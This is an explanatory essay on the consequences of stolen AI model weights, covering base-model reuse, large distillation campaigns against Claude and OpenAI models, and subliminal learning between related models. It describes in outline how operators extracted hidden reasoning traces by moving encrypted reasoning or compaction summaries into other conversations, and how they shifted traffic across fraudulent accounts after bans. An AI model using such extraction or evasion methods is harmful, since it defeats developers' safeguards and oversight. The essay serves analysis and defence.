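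In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral showed that their AI agents could get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that the agents reached sales, personnel and IT data, including job offers, meeting notes and Slack messages. Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it closed the access that day.

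The same month, outside researchers disclosed a flaw at OpenAI that exposed its models' hidden reasoning, but there was no sign that anyone had accessed the weights.

Both incidents are mildly reassuring about the weights, which seem to be better protected than office files. But office files can help someone plan a more serious break-in, just as the data stolen from Mercor reportedly helped the unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview.

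### Successors on the same base

Developers often build several releases on one base model. If *w*(base) stands for the base model's weights and *d* for the changes that later training makes to them, two successive releases are

*w*(old) = *w*(base) + *d*(old)

*w*(new) = *w*(base) + *d*(new)

A thief who has the base already has the part that cost the most to make and lacks only *d*(new). But the thief can't calculate *d*(new) from the leaked file, so a leak of the base does not expose later versions built on it.

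DeepSeek's publications show that a developer can keep building on one base model for at least a year. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and built R1 on the same base a month later. For V3.1, in August 2025, it trained that base on about 840 billion more tokens, adding less than 6% to the original 14.8 trillion. V3.2, released that December, still derived from the same base. Someone who had stolen the base at the start would have shared a foundation with DeepSeek's main models throughout that year.

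Closed developers disclose less. SemiAnalysis reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pre-training run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o, released in May 2024. If that is right, OpenAI relied on older base models for about 18 months, a period that included the release of GPT-5.

Reusing a base model saves a lot of money. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, nearly all of it for pre-training. It later estimated that turning the V3 base into R1 cost $294,000, about 5% as much. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments, and the leading American models cost far more to train.

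A developer whose base model has leaked can train a new one, as NovelAI did when it moved to Stable Diffusion XL. The developer would probably have replaced the base eventually to get a better model, so the leak mainly adds the expense of doing so early. Until the new base is ready, every release is still built on the leaked one.

The changes missing from the leaked weights can be valuable, though. A thief with GLM-5.2's base would have had to repeat most of the post-training that made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking. Having one model's weights can still help a thief find faults in related models, because models with a common base tend to share weaknesses.

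### Training the old copy on the new model's answers

If a developer sells access to a newer model, a thief can train a stolen copy of an older model on the newer one's answers. This is called distillation, and the thief can target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask, as the Washington think tank CNAS explains (2026).

Early evidence suggested that imitating a model by training on its output did not work very well. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion weights on as much as 150 million tokens of mostly ChatGPT output. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving showed that the imitators had gained little of ChatGPT's ability, except on tasks well covered by their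 training examples, even though they had picked up its confident, well-organised style. More examples did little to close the gap, but a better base model helped considerably.

This worsens the risk for a developer whose model has leaked, because the imitators failed largely for lack of a strong base model, which a stolen frontier model provides. The answers have also become more useful to imitators. A reasoning trace, the record of a reasoning model's intermediate steps, shows which approaches the model abandoned and how it corrected its mistakes. Developers usually hide these traces from customers and show summaries instead.

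In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore follow a developer's updates almost as quickly as an ordinary customer can.

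Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes a later and larger accusation, that people affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a much higher count for Alibaba and added figures for other companies. The daily averages here are each total divided by the number of days it covers.

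| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Even campaigns of this size are affordable. If the 151 million answers to Alibaba had averaged 1,000 tokens, they would have cost about $3.8 million at Claude Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million output tokens. The questions would have added to the cost, and stolen payment cards and login keys would have reduced it.

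Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept exchanges as training material. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so banning its accounts would not have cut off its supply.

The report may also help explain how GLM-5.3 improved so much without a new base model. Anthropic alleges that before GLM-5.3's release, Zhipu distilled another American company's leading model on hacking problems and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. It says Zhipu had first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up after the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. If this is true, some of the improvement that seemed to come from Zhipu's own post-training came indirectly from its American rivals' models.

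These accusations come from a competitor, although Anthropic says it has high confidence in them. US agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved by training on them.

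OpenAI reported a campaign against its models at the end of September. It grew from low-level activity on 1 July to 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). The operators copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and got a model to write it out in another. OpenAI stresses in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that they did not break the encryption or get into a database. The company linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but published no evidence for the link.

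OpenAI added protections in August, but they did not cover a related weakness. Its systems can compress a long conversation into an encrypted summary, a feature called compaction. Researchers at the security firm Xint found that they could hide one model's reasoning in such a summary and have an older model repeat it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint warned that the method could support large-scale distillation, but did not report training a model on the reasoning it had extracted.

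By November OpenAI had much better results in its own tests. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, citing OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*). OpenAI also trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, and those that saw exact traces did better than those that saw summaries. So hiding the traces reduces what a distiller gains but doesn't eliminate it.

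It also hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that people pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. Developers could instead rewrite the traces before showing them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested a method that made traces much less useful for training while keeping the answers correct. The method could also leave a watermark in any student model trained on the traces, with almost no false alarms in detection. The watermark helps identify a distiller only after the distiller has trained the model.

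Anthropic, too, now has Claude summarise its reasoning, and the company can require users who seem suspicious to prove their identity. But when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that the kinds of request distillers make can also have innocent uses, which makes distillers hard to identify.

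Still, the developer has more control over distillation than over any other way of keeping up with its newer models. The newer model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can slow distillers down, make the answers they collect less useful and sometimes catch them. But a thief with a leaked copy needs far fewer answers than someone starting from a weak model, and a small campaign is harder to notice.

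### When the old and new models are related

A leaked copy may have a further advantage if it shares a base with the model it learns from. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to the preference, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different bases.

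They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Its simplest version takes only a few lines. Let both models start from the same weights, *w*. The teacher takes a small training step and ends at *w* + *εd*, where *d* is the direction that most quickly reduces its error on some new trait and *ε* is a small number. For any unrelated question, let *J* be the table of numbers that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs now differ from the original model's by about *εJd*. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by

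*s* = *αε* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where *α* is the size of the student's step and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged. The product of the two directions shows whether the student moves the same way as the teacher:

*d* · *s* = *αε* |*Jd*|²

A square is never negative, so the student can't move in the opposite direction from the teacher. It moves at least partly the same way, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs in question. With small enough steps, the student's error on the new trait also falls, even though the training examples are unrelated to that trait.

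*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theorem's guarantee assumes identical starting weights and a single step. Real training takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the theorem does not ensure that later steps still go in the right direction once the teacher has moved far from the starting weights. A developer's successor model may have had months of further training, which would put it well outside what the theorem covers.

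*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much relatedness matters by training small models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were copies of one model in the Pythia family, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for that animal than any untreated control, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. So the effect doesn't strictly require a shared start, but it was far stronger with one.

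Tang and colleagues also found that a preference could pass from a teacher to a student taken from a different stage of the same pre-training run. This is closer to the situation of a thief whose copy is older than the live model. When students had access to the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only its text, related models no longer had a consistent advantage. Developers of closed models do not normally give customers that much information.

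*Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar effect with a skill, which a thief could use, unlike an animal preference. A teacher model fine-tuned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated questions. A student from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student from a different base model gained essentially nothing, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

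Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect depends on LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and disappears when all the weights are trained. Tang and colleagues, however, found it after training all the weights of one small model.

This means that a leaked relative of a live model could learn more from the live model's ordinary answers than their content. Even if the developer filtered out everything about a sensitive skill, training on the remaining answers might still move the copy slightly towards that skill. The copy might also pick up the live model's refusals, which would hinder the thief. But the known gains in skill are small, and a thief who can get answers that demonstrate a skill directly would gain much more by training on those. The developer should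 be able to remove most of the extra advantage by building later versions on a new base model.

### Using a stolen model for research

A thief can also use the stolen model to help build its successor, which was Banerjee's main worry about unreleased models. Companies already get some of this help through ordinary accounts. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments and study model architecture, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic can ban those accounts, but it could not stop someone who was running Claude from stolen weights.

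*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, is a forecast that describes such a theft through a story about invented companies. In mid-2026 a Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain. OpenBrain then builds Agent-2, which triples the speed at which the company improves its methods. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, and DeepCent hurries to get the model running on its own chips. Later that year DeepCent is only about two months behind, partly because of the theft and partly because China has pooled its computing power.

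AI 2027 projects that DeepCent, the thief, would gain less than OpenBrain, the developer, because DeepCent has fewer chips for running the model and for experiments. OpenBrain's gains are also limited in the scenario. When it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, its methods improve only four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, because programming is only one part of research.

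A simple formula shows why. If experiments take up a share *q* of research time and a model makes everything else *k* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)/*k*)

Suppose experiments take 30% of the developer's research time and the model makes the rest of the work ten times faster, so that research goes 2.7 times as fast overall. A thief with fewer chips might spend 60% of its time waiting for experiments, and the same model would speed up its research only 1.6 times. Each month, the developer would pull ahead by another 1.1 months of normal progress, compared with 1.7 without the theft. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a thief can benefit a good deal from a stolen model and still fall further behind.

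By the same formula, if the developer's next model made the other work 20 times faster, the developer's overall speed-up would rise only from 2.7 to 3.0. If the thief's copy were only half as good as assumed, the thief's overall speed-up would fall only from 1.6 to 1.5. For research, then, a shortage of chips may limit a thief much more than the age of the copy does, and withholding newer models would do little to slow the thief further.
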